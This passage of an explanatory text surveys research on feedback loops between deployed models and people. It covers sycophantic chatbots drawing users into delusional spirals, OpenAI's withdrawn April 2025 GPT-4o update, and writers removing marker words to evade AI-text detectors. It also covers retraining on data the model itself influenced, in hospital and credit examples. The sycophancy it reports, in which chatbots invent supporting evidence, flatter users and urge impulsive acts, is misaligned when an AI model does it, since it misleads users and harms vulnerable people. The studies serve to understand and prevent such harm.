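*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models such a conversation mathematically. In the model, vaccines are safe, but the user is undecided about whether they are. In each round she states an opinion at random, in proportion to her beliefs. If she thinks it 60 percent likely that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60 percent of the time. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth with probability 0.6. When it replies impartially, it reports one of them at random. When it replies sycophantically, it reports evidence for the opinion she has just stated, and invents it if necessary. She assumes every reply is impartial and updates her belief by the rules of probability.

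Each reply multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 1.5. A single reply can therefore take her from 50 to 60 percent, and she reaches 99 percent once one view has had 12 more supporting replies than the other. If 80 percent of replies are sycophantic and p is her current belief in the false view, the chance that the next reply supports that view is

0.8·p + 0.2·0.4

At the start, p is 0.5 and the chance of a misleading reply is 0.48, so the replies on average move her slightly toward the truth. One misleading reply raises p to 0.6 and the chance of another to 0.56. Above p = 0.525, the replies on average push her further from the truth. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of a misleading reply stays at 0.4 whatever she believes.

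Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. The share of users who became 99 percent sure of a false view was close to zero with an impartial chatbot and rose to half when every reply was sycophantic. They also tested a chatbot that replaced the sycophantic replies with random claims that did not depend on the user's opinion. Both chatbots supported the false view equally often in the first round, but the sycophantic one misled more users at every level tested, and this difference is the effect of the feedback loop. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made false certainty rarer but did not prevent it, because the chatbot could still select which truths to report. Warning users about sycophancy also helped only partly.

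The simulated user hears only from the chatbot and never loses interest. A real person who also asks a nurse gets evidence that doesn't depend on what she last typed to the chatbot. The simulation therefore shows that agreement alone can produce false certainty, but not how often it does among real users.

Batista and Griffiths prove that if a chatbot always draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis, rational users on average get no closer to the truth, although each grows more confident. Some would become surer of one view and others of its opposite, so a company that tracked only its users' average opinion could miss the loop.

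They also tested the idea on 557 people, who had to guess a hidden rule for sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people's first guess in such tasks is narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence and received another set from a chatbot. If someone guesses "increases by two" and then sees 8-10-12, the new set fits the guess and so can't show that it is wrong.

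One group received even numbers from a random list prepared in advance, so their guesses could not affect what they saw next. In this group, 29.5 percent found the rule, compared with 5.9 percent of those who used GPT-5.1 without special instructions and 8.4 percent of those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guess. Batista and Griffiths report that the ordinary chatbot raised confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one.

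A gap of 23.6 percentage points is large for such a short conversation, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 13 to 34 points. But some of the gap may not come from the loop, because the ordinary chatbot might have offered sets like 8-10-12 no matter what people guessed. Showing some participants the sets the chatbot chose for somebody else would test this.

### Conversations of thousands of messages

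Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in real conversations. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots donated their chat logs, which contained 390,447 messages. A language model labelled 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion, meaning an impossible or highly implausible belief. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which describes these conversations in more detail, found that the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 percent of their messages.

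Mehta and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades over time. They estimated four paths of influence separately. The table gives each path's strength and average influence in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The half-life is the number of turns the influenced party takes before the effect falls by half.

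| Path | Strength of one message | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to the same user later | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later replies | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the next reply, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's earlier replies had the largest accumulated influence on its later ones, multiplying the odds by about 3 on average. This influence acts through the context and doesn't require the user to believe anything. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

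The statistical model fitted the data much worse without the path from chatbot to user. Mehta and colleagues read this as support for a two-way loop, but caution that the order of events can't prove cause and effect. The labelling model missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. The chatbot's reply to a missed message would often be delusional too, so the reply would help predict the user's next message even if it didn't influence them. Worsening illness could also make later messages more delusional regardless of the replies. Because most participants came from a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots, the study can't show how common such conversations are.

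### How far to trust simulated users

Inducing delusions in volunteers would be unethical, so researchers often have a language model play the user. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) reports 300 simulated conversations in which the user and the chatbot each made the other more paranoid. The result depends on whether the simulated user reacts as a person would.

Comparisons with real people give reasons to doubt simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks that users needed an assistant's help to complete. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and rarely showed realistic frustration, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users in retail tasks made assistants look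 better than they were when the tasks were moderately difficult and worse when they were hard. Simulated users were also poorer substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other users, so no single correction factor could fix the errors.

These comparisons concern practical tasks rather than beliefs, but a simulated user that goes along with everything might still spiral more easily than a person would, and one that never loses patience won't end the conversation. Simulators are therefore more useful for finding possible failures or comparing two versions of an assistant than for estimating how many real users a loop will affect.

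### Memory between conversations

A user can break the loop within a conversation by starting a new one, unless the assistant has a memory. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes memory systems that extract short notes from each conversation, retrieve the relevant ones later and insert them into the context. If the man's suspicion about his colleague is saved as a note in March, it can influence a reply in June even if he hasn't mentioned it again.

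*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured how such material changes replies. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States asked a chatbot everyday questions, sending an average of 90 prompts each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without material from these conversations. Adding a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

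Part of the effect may be unrelated to the user, since Gemini 2.5 Pro became 9 percent more agreeable and Llama 4 Scout 15 percent when the context contained invented conversations instead of real ones. Jain and colleagues also used the same advice questions with and without the added context, and the participants never responded to the advice. The study therefore measured how past conversations affect a reply, but not how that reply affects the next conversation.

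### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

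The update had generally done well on stored test questions, including those on the model's behaviour. OpenAI had also given it to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers who had chatted with the model said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no pre-release test that measured it. The company decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' concerns.

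The main fault probably lay in training. OpenAI had added a reward for the kinds of replies that users gave a thumbs-up. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the reward signal that kept sycophancy in check, though each had looked beneficial alone. The model was therefore already sycophantic before its release, and a test for sycophancy on fixed prompts might have caught the problem.

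The loop with users starts when someone answers a flattering reply with a bolder claim. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI acknowledges that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up shows only that a user liked one reply, so it can't show how her beliefs change over fifty. The trial with live users did include the loop, but its measures would have counted a misled user as satisfied. Neither of OpenAI's accounts measures whether conversations became more extreme as they went on, so the loop's share of the harm is unknown. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

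*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports a 2026 experiment in which some participants made a decision without a chatbot, while others first discussed it with an ordinary chatbot or with one instructed to help them feel confident in the way they were leaning. The researchers could compare what people decided, whether or not they had enjoyed the conversation, which is more informative than a rating. But the conversations lasted four minutes at most, too short to reveal a loop that takes weeks to develop.

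After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to testers who talk to the model, and let volunteers try some updates early. The sycophancy test addresses the training fault. The company would be more likely to notice the loop if volunteers used an update for several weeks.

### What the training data already contain

The electricity company's old records contained no messages to customers. Developers of chat assistants, however, train their models partly on conversations with several turns, which show how people, or simulated people, responded to earlier replies. OpenAI's thumbs-up data also came from people who were already using ChatGPT. The training data therefore includes some evidence of the feedback channel, and developers can estimate some of the channel's short-term effects before release.

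The data may contain few conversations as long as those that cause the most concern. Jain and colleagues note that WildChat, a widely used collection of real conversations, averages only 2.5 turns per user. The people in the study by Mehta and colleagues exchanged thousands of messages with their chatbots. Estimating the effect of the thousandth reply from conversations of two or three turns means extrapolating far beyond the data.

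The users and the scale may also be new. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so even a reaction too rare to appear in a training set or a small trial could affect thousands of people. The people in the training data were also responding to an earlier model, and users may respond differently if the new one is warmer or more persuasive.

### Writers who learn what detectors flag

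Input feedback can also develop over months and across a whole population. A *detector* of machine-written text estimates from the wording whether someone used a language model. One simple method counts words that models use unusually often, such as "delve". Once the list of these words is public, writers can remove them and keep using the model. As with the loan applicant's extra credit lines, the input changes but the fact it is used to estimate does not.

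Suppose writers used a model for 2,000 of 10,000 abstracts, and "delve" appears in 2 percent of those and 0.1 percent of the rest. The word then appears in 40 assisted abstracts and 8 unassisted ones, so 83 percent of the abstracts containing it are assisted. If the writers who use the model cut the word back to 0.1 percent of their abstracts, it appears in 2 assisted abstracts and 8 unassisted ones. The share falls to 20 percent, so searching for the word finds assisted abstracts no better than picking at random.

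Researchers have measured such changes in published papers. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives figures for abstracts in journals published by MDPI.

| Word | Measure | 2022 | 2024 | Latest year |
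|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | uses per 10,000 words, CHI | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 (2026) |
| underscore | uses per 10,000 words, CHI | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 (2026) |
| delve | share of MDPI abstracts | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% (2025) |
| crucial | share of MDPI abstracts | 3.5% | 9.9% | 7.9% (2025) |
| enhance | share of MDPI abstracts | 3.2% | 8.9% | 11.6% (2025) |

Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, tracked 31 words associated with language models in the abstracts of engineering articles. In 2025 these words appeared 55.4 times per 10,000 words, about twice the 27.0 that the trend before 2023 predicted. The decline of "delve" therefore doesn't mean that writers gave up language models, though a detector that relied on that word would have shown falling use.

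It is less clear who removed the word. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that several marker words began to decline in preprint abstracts in April 2024, just after researchers had drawn attention to them. They attribute the decline to writers, because a new model released in May could not have caused a drop in April. Kosch and colleagues think it more likely that newer models stopped producing the words, since some marker words declined while others kept rising. But writers who deleted only the most notorious words would produce the same pattern. The conference data can't show whether the decline began before the new model's release, because the 2024 papers were submitted in September 2023, before the words became notorious, and the next year's papers came after both the publicity and the new model.

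Both explanations may be partly right. If developers changed their models because readers had begun to mock "delve", the published lists still caused the decline, but indirectly, through the developers.

Some detectors compute a score from the whole text instead of counting words. Geng and Trotta tested one of these, Binoculars, on preprint abstracts and found that its average score had not changed over the years. This is weak evidence that writers have adapted to such scores, because the detector barely distinguished original abstracts from versions that a language model had revised. The same experiment showed that adaptation can be easy. Telling the model to avoid four marker words made them much less frequent, although some still appeared.

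Updating the list is the obvious fix, but each new list gives writers something else to avoid, and whoever compiles the next one has to work from text that earlier lists have already changed. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) left out words whose use had levelled off or fallen after March 2024 and kept 15 expected to remain informative. It also notes that writers can easily replace a suspicious word but will find it harder to naturally add the words that models tend to leave out. Detectors that look for missing words may therefore last longer.

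## Retraining on data the model has influenced

Compiling a new list of suspicious words is a simple form of *retraining*, or fitting a model again to newer data. Engineers usually retrain when a model's accuracy falls, and this works for ordinary drift. For example, if many customers have bought heat pumps, recent records show how much power the pumps use. But records from after release also contain people's responses to the old model's output, and that output stops when a new model replaces the old one.

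Suppose the electricity company refits its model every month, using only data from the evenings since the last refit. If each unit of forecast above 80 cuts demand by half a unit, successive forecasts for a cold evening are 100, 90, 95, 92.5 and so on, approaching the consistent value of 93.3. The same thing happened when the company published each evening's peak as its next forecast. In this case retraining corrects the forecasts without the company having to estimate how customers respond.

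Suppose each unit of forecast above 80 cuts demand by 1.2 units, and forecasts below 80 raise demand at the same rate because customers take them as a sign of plentiful power. The forecasts run 100, 76, 104.8, 70.2. Each model fits the previous month's evenings perfectly but misses the next month's by more than the model before it did, with errors of 24, 28.8 and 34.6 units. If customers ignore forecasts below 80, the errors stop growing, but the forecasts alternate between 100 and 76 for as long as the company keeps refitting.

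The arithmetic is the same as for the electricity prices that changed every five minutes, but each swing now takes two months. Engineers could easily mistake the swings for ordinary drift and retrain more often, which would only speed them up.

The choice of training data also matters. If the engineers fit each model to all the evenings since release, the forecasts run 100, 76, 90.4, 89.4 and settle at the consistent value of 89.1, even though customers respond as strongly as before. Averaging makes each correction smaller than the last. But if the engineers also keep the ten years of records from before release, the old evenings outweigh the new ones. Ten winters at 100 and one at 76 average 97.8, which is still almost 9 units above the consistent value.

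### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out a general condition under which retraining settles. In their framework, D(θ) is the distribution of the data after the release of a model with parameters θ. The engineers measure the model's error on a record z by a loss ℓ(z; θ), such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. They release a model, collect records, and choose the parameters that would have worked best on those records:

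θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues call this *repeated risk minimisation*. They proved that it converges to a single model from any starting point if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity, the most that the distribution of the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the records or the parameters change. If β is large, a small shift in the data can pull the parameters a long way.
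- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If γ is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of the best parameters, which holds them in place when the data shift.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ. If the model's only parameter is its forecast for a cold evening and the loss is squared error, β equals γ, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The demand forecast settled with a response of 0.5 and diverged with a response of 1.2, as the theorem suggests.

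The sensitivity doesn't capture the direction of the response, which affects which remedy works. When a higher forecast lowers demand, smaller corrections can stop the swings, as averaging did. If each extra unit of forecast raised demand by 1.2 units instead, every refit would move the forecast further in the same direction, and smaller corrections would only slow that movement.

All of the conditions are necessary. For example, Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail when the loss has no curvature, even if people barely respond to the model. When the loss is a straight line, the best parameter is always at one end of its allowed range, so a tiny shift in the data can move it to the other end, and the next shift can move it back.

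A model that violates the condition may still settle. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains on 18,357 real credit records. Borrowers could change three of the ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly but did not settle when they responded strongly. A variant that adjusts the parameters by one small step per round also settled when responses were weak, although none of the settings met the condition that guarantees settling. The simulation used a formula for the borrowers' response, so it doesn't show how strongly real applicants respond to a bank's model.

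The theorem also assumes unlimited data. Perdomo and colleagues could guarantee only that retraining on a limited number of records ends up close to the stable model, and only if ε is below half the original limit. The number of records they require grows exponentially with the number of variables in each record.

Neural networks don't meet the original theory's condition, because their loss is not convex in the parameters, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that the theory assumes a smooth response without deriving it from what people want. This lets the theory cover any smooth response, whatever its cause, but gives a company no way to work out ε from its customers' interests. Perdomo's 2025 theorem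 doesn't need smoothness, but it concerns forecasts that are right on average, which can be worthless, and it doesn't establish whether ordinary retraining settles.

### Accuracy gained by changing the outcome

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that the first model's release produces, so retraining it on that data changes nothing. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest error when each model is judged on the data that its own release produces. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and their formulas also apply to a simplified bank.

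Suppose the bank lends to two equally large groups. If it gave everyone a predicted risk of 50 percent, the default rate would be 70 percent in one group and 30 percent in the other. Each percentage point of predicted risk above 50 raises the interest rate enough to add a quarter of a point to the default rate, and each point below 50 reduces the default rate by the same amount. The two groups mirror each other, so the table shows only the riskier one.

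| Model | Predicted risk | Share that defaults | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before release | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Performatively stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Performatively optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model's risk predictions are 10 percentage points too high, yet it still has the smallest error. Its high predictions make more borrowers default, and outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain. The bank would therefore get the best accuracy score from the model that causes the most defaults in this group.

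Ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for this advantage. If the bank released the 90 percent prediction and then refitted the model, the new prediction would be 80 percent, because retraining takes the latest outcomes as given. But if the bank released all three models in separate regions and selected the one with the smallest error, it would keep the one that predicts 90 percent, even if nobody at the bank intended to influence defaults.

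The same selection can weaken useful warnings. Suppose a high predicted risk leads to financial advice, and each point of predicted risk above 50 lowers the default rate by a quarter of a point. The stable prediction is then 66 percent, but the most accurate one is 63.3 percent, which slightly understates the resulting default rate of 66.7 percent. The weaker warning prevents fewer defaults, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

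Perdomo and colleagues prove that a model can become more accurate by influencing the outcomes it predicts, but they don't test this on real borrowers, and their credit simulation is about retraining. The hospital score whose AUC rose when doctors withdrew care is also a worked example. These results show that choosing models for accuracy can favour self-fulfilling predictions, but they don't show how often companies have chosen a model for this reason.

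The stable and optimal models are close together when people respond weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes as the records change. But a company may struggle to find the optimal model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that engineers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once on the data gathered after its release, but to confirm that it is optimal, they would have to know how every alternative would perform after its own release. They add that stability and optimality are unrelated without assumptions such as smoothness.

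A bank may care more about reducing defaults than about either kind of accuracy. Fybish and Susnjak describe two positions, taken from the philosopher Khosrowi, on how forecasters should treat people's responses to their forecasts. One is that forecasters should correct for these responses, and the other is that they may welcome responses that lead to better outcomes. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first can mean giving up benefits and the second can let forecasters' values undermine the credibility of their forecasts.

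### Successful warnings and the next model

In the thousand-patient example, 200 flagged patients had a 40 percent risk of cardiac arrest, and treatment halved it. Suppose the hospital refits its score every year. The first refit uses data from the treated patients, so it estimates a 20 percent risk for similar patients. If the hospital sends warnings only above 30 percent, doctors receive none for these patients in the second year, and 80 of them have an arrest instead of 40. The next refit uses data from these untreated patients, so the estimate returns to 40 percent and the warnings resume. As the cycle repeats, 40 more patients have an arrest every second year than if the hospital had kept the original score.

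Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, use the term *naive updating* for refitting a risk score without accounting for how people acted on the previous one. For example, analysts record a patient's condition in January, staff act on the score in February, and in December the analysts fit the next score to the January condition and the later outcome. If the first score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, doctors take patients off it. The records still list these patients as taking the drug in January, so the next score underestimates its danger. Liley and colleagues compare this to a health service that sees little influenza after a mass vaccination and concludes that people no longer need the vaccine.

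They describe the sequence of scores for one kind of patient as

next score = h(current score)

where h gives the risk that remains after staff have acted on the current score. A higher score leads to more intervention and so to a lower remaining risk, which means that h always slopes downwards and exactly one score predicts its own effect. If the slope at that score is −1 or steeper, the sequence never settles unless it starts there, and it ends up alternating between two values. More data would not prevent this, because Liley and colleagues assume that every score estimates the latest risks perfectly.

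Patients can be worse off even when the scores do settle. Suppose doctors do more for patients with higher scores, and the reduction in risk is proportional to the score, so that a score of 20 percent cuts the risk by a quarter and a score of 40 percent halves it. Repeated refitting then settles on a score of 26.7 percent. This score is well calibrated, but it leads doctors to reduce the risk by only a third, so about 53 of the 200 patients have an arrest each year. If the hospital had kept the first score, only 40 would have had one, even though that score was wrong by 20 percentage points after release.

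Naive updating can also make a better model look worse. Liley and colleagues simulated a crude first model that gave every patient one of two risks, and a second that could represent how risk truly varied between patients. Without interventions, the average difference between predicted and true risk was 0.124 for the first model and 0.056 for the second. When the first model guided care and the second was trained on the resulting records, the second model's error rose to 0.197. The interventions lowered the risk of patients above the first model's cut-off and let it rise for those below, which created a jump that the second model's smooth curve couldn't fit. Someone who compared 0.124 with 0.197 would reject the better method, so Liley and colleagues recommend comparing the two methods on data from the same period.

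These results come from a mathematical model and simulated patients. The analysis assumes that each year brings new patients and that the population otherwise stays the same. It also assumes that analysts discard data from earlier years, which hospitals don't have to do.

### False alarms that become training data

Retraining leads to a different error when a warning causes the outcome it predicts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 intensive care patients will die whatever doctors do, and the other 900 will survive with proper treatment. A model wrongly predicts death for 180 of the 900, a *false positive rate* of 20 percent. If doctors trust every prediction and give only palliative care to the patients predicted to die, all 180 die.

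The records now show 280 deaths and 720 survivors, and the model flagged none of the survivors, so it appears to produce no false alarms. If the hospital accepts a false alarm rate of 20 percent, the engineers can lower the threshold until the model flags 144 of the 720. The model then flags 324 of the 900 patients who could have survived, or 36 percent. Another round raises this to 49 percent. The AUC doesn't reveal this, because lowering the threshold doesn't change the order in which the model ranks the patients.

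Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the process with the records of 31,269 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death, they changed the patient's record from survival to death before the next update. They also reset the threshold after each update to keep the apparent false positive rate constant. When they updated a logistic regression model 50 times, its false positive rate on unaltered test records kept rising from 0.2, while its AUC stayed stable.

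The problem sometimes shows up in the AUC. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the AUC of the regularly updated model fell below that of a model not updated since 1997. Without feedback, updating improved the AUC. This comparison is less clear than the first, because Adam and colleagues tested the updated model against the altered records.

The amount of unaffected data made a large difference. In another experiment, Adam and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and added altered records until a statistical test detected the loop.

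| Initial false positive rate | Final rate with 100 original records | Final rate with 1,000 original records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.254 after 40 new records | 0.051 after 440 |
| 0.10 | 0.265 after 40 | 0.100 after 60 |
| 0.20 | 0.456 after 30 | 0.192 after 20 |

The first row gives the fairest comparison, because new records made up about 30 percent of the data in both cases. The false positive rate rose fivefold with 100 original records and hardly at all with 1,000. In the other two rows, the larger datasets contained too few new records to show much. A model fitted to 100 records is unreliable even without feedback, so the loop may not explain all of the increase.

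Adam and colleagues found that refitting only to the previous year's records was among the worst methods, although earlier research on the same hospital had recommended it for adapting to a new record system. Recent records are the most useful when the hospital itself has changed, but the model has also influenced them the most. Refitting to all the records, including the original training data, slowed the rise in false positives.

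Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst case, because whenever the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the doctor trusts the prediction, the patient dies. When the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement, the false positive rate rose more slowly. Lowering their trust as the false positive rate rose helped with one type of model but not with random forests. With random forests, the rising threshold made the rate look low on the original records, so the doctors kept trusting the model.

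### Estimating the response from closed-loop records

A company could avoid these errors if it knew how much people respond. It has records of evenings with messages only after release, and a simple comparison of those evenings can give the wrong size for the response, or even the wrong direction.

Suppose each unit of forecast above 80 cuts peak demand by 0.5 units. Without messages, demand would peak at 90 on an ordinary evening and at 100 on an equally cold evening with a big football match on television. The control room knows about the matches and publishes forecasts of 90 and 100, but the engineers' records don't include them. Customers' responses bring the ordinary peak down to 85 and the match-day peak down to 90. In the records, a forecast 10 units higher goes with a peak 5 units higher. An engineer would conclude that each unit of forecast raises demand by 0.5, although the true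 effect is a cut of 0.5.

The error comes from a correlation between the message and an unmeasured cause of the outcome. If b is the true effect of the message s and u stands for the unmeasured causes, a simple regression on evenings with the same weather estimates

b + Cov(s, u)/Var(s)

Cov(s, u) measures how much the message and the unmeasured causes rise and fall together, and Var(s) measures how much the message varies. In the example, u rises by 10 whenever s rises by 10, so the second term is 1 and the estimate is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. Data from more evenings would make the estimate more precise but no closer to −0.5.

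The same bias can arise even if nobody in the control room uses private knowledge. A trade fair that is missing from the records might raise demand all week. Monday's high peak becomes an input to Tuesday's forecast, so Tuesday's message is high on an evening when the fair is also raising demand. This feedback through past demand creates a correlation between the message and the fair's effect on demand.

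The company can remove this bias by varying the message at random. Before publishing each forecast, it could toss a coin and add 2 units for heads or subtract 2 for tails. Football matches and trade fairs don't depend on the coin, so over many evenings they are equally common after heads and after tails. The published forecasts differ by 4 units on average. If peaks are on average 2 units lower after heads, the effect is −2/4, or −0.5 units per unit added to the forecast. The coin toss also separates the effect of the message from that of the weather.

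If unrelated causes typically move the peak by 5 units up or down, the company needs to make small random changes to its forecast on about 625 cold evenings to estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.1. Randomly adding or subtracting 10 units would reduce this to 25 evenings, but the company would knowingly be publishing forecasts that are wrong by 10 units. It could learn faster by varying the message between districts or households on the same evening.

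### Recording, withholding and modelling

Many organisations can start by recording what the model predicted, who received the prediction and what they did in response. If the hospital adds treatment as an input when it refits its score, the score could distinguish a 20 percent risk with treatment from a 40 percent risk without it. But this works only if some flagged patients went untreated and were comparable to those who were treated, just as the bank that made its interest rate an input needed comparable borrowers with different rates.

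The doctors' choices can also bias the records the way the football matches did. Suppose that 100 of the 200 flagged patients have a risk of 60 percent and the other 100 a risk of 20 percent, for reasons that doctors can see at the bedside but that aren't in the database. Doctors treat only the sicker group and halve its risk to 30 percent. The records then show more arrests among treated patients than among untreated ones, so a model with treatment as an input would predict that treatment raises the risk.

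A hospital can collect outcomes that the model hasn't influenced by withholding the score from a randomly chosen group of patients, called a holdout. Liley and colleagues show that a model fitted only to this group estimates what a patient's risk would be without score-guided care, and the hospital doesn't need to know how doctors respond to the score. But if the hospital withholds the score from 10 percent of the thousand patients, about 20 high-risk patients go without a warning, and 8 of them have an arrest instead of 4. An estimate based on 20 patients also has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. Combining ten years of holdouts would reduce the margin to about 7 points, but the hospital's patients and treatments may have changed by then.

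Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analysed how much unaffected data is enough in a related case. Some people tag their photographs by hand, others let a model do it, and the developer later retrains on both. Suppose each round adds m photographs tagged by people and k tagged by the model, and each newly trained model is on average at most δ more biased than its training data. However many rounds follow, the total increase in bias is then at most

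δ·(m + k)/m

If δ is 1 percentage point, the limit is 2 points when people tag half of the new photographs and 10 points when they tag a tenth. The result doesn't transfer directly to hospitals, where a prediction can change what happens to the patient as well as the label in the database. But it suggests that a steady supply of unaffected records can keep a loop stable even if those records are a minority.

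Discarding suspect records is easier than maintaining a holdout. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, leaving out every new record that the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the altered ones. This method also removes patients who would have died anyway, so the model learns about high-risk patients mainly from the original data. Adam and colleagues caution that the result depends heavily on the dataset, because on theirs the method improved the AUC even without feedback.

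Engineers can model the response without withholding anything. In the demand example with a response of 1.2, a forecast of 100 led to a peak of 76, and a forecast of 76 led to a peak of 104.8. Engineers who keep both results can draw a straight line through them, calculate a response of −1.2 per unit and publish the consistent forecast of 89.1. Ordinary refitting would use only the latest result and publish 104.8.

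Ordinary drift can distort such an estimate. Suppose a factory closes between the two forecasts and lowers demand by 10 units, making the second peak 94.8. The engineers then estimate a response of about −0.8 and publish 86.5, which is 4.4 units too high. If they had refitted instead, they would have published 94.8, which is 22.6 units too high. In this example, even a poor model of the response is much better than none, though that depends on the response being strong and close to linear. Liley and colleagues note that with data from several periods, analysts could detect and avoid oscillations, but would struggle to separate the effects of interventions from ordinary drift without observing people more often.

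Engineers who model the response also have to decide what the model should predict. An electricity company needs to predict demand after customers have read its forecast, while a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know the risk without treatment. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain causal assumptions, analysts can combine records from before and after release to keep estimating what would happen without the model. Retraining with this correction leaves the predictions unchanged as long as the underlying risks stay the same. The corrected model doesn't have the smallest possible error after release, because its predictions leave out its own effect by design.

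Liley and colleagues also consider changing how staff use the score. A hospital could prescribe the treatment for each level of risk, so that analysts know what staff did and can allow for it, but regulators might then treat the whole procedure as a medical device. Alternatively, staff could keep acting on the old score, then act on a new one that estimates the risk that remains. The new score would then be used under the same conditions as in its training data. Liley and colleagues analyse this second approach only in a simplified case, in a part of the preprint that was not peer reviewed. In that case, the steps can bring everyone towards the same level of risk, which might take more treatment than a hospital can afford, and under some assumptions the scores fluctuate chaotically.

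A holdout and a model of the response can complement each other. The electricity company could use its model to choose the forecast and send no messages to a few randomly selected districts. If a factory closes, demand falls by a similar amount in the districts with and without messages, so the engineers can avoid mistaking the closure for a change in how customers respond.

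## Detecting the new loop by randomising what users see

The comparison is fair only if the electricity company chooses at random which districts get no texts. If it chose the districts that had complained about the texts, their demand might differ from that of other districts for reasons unrelated to the forecast.

Comparing successive forecasts can't reveal the loop either. Cold weather usually lasts several days, and Monday's demand is an input to Tuesday's forecast, so one high forecast tends to follow another. This was already true in the two years when no customer saw the forecast. Wager and colleagues point out that today's and tomorrow's predictions are almost always strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other. A weak correlation is also inconclusive, because either a self-defeating forecast or changeable weather could cause it.

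The engineers can avoid this problem by tossing a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each forecast, as in the test of customers' response to messages. If the next day's forecasts then differ between heads and tails, only people's response and chance could have caused the difference, and the engineers can calculate how large a difference chance would normally produce.

### Adding noise to each prediction

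Wager and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. Suppose a search engine scores 100,000 results by how likely they are to be news, and features the ones with high scores. The engineers add a small random number, called *noise*, to each score before publishing it. The next day, the model scores the same results again from fresh data, and the engineers check whether the new scores depend on the previous day's noise. If featured results attract more clicks and clicks raise the score, results that received positive noise will have higher new scores on average.

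The estimate is the slope of a regression of the next prediction on the noise:

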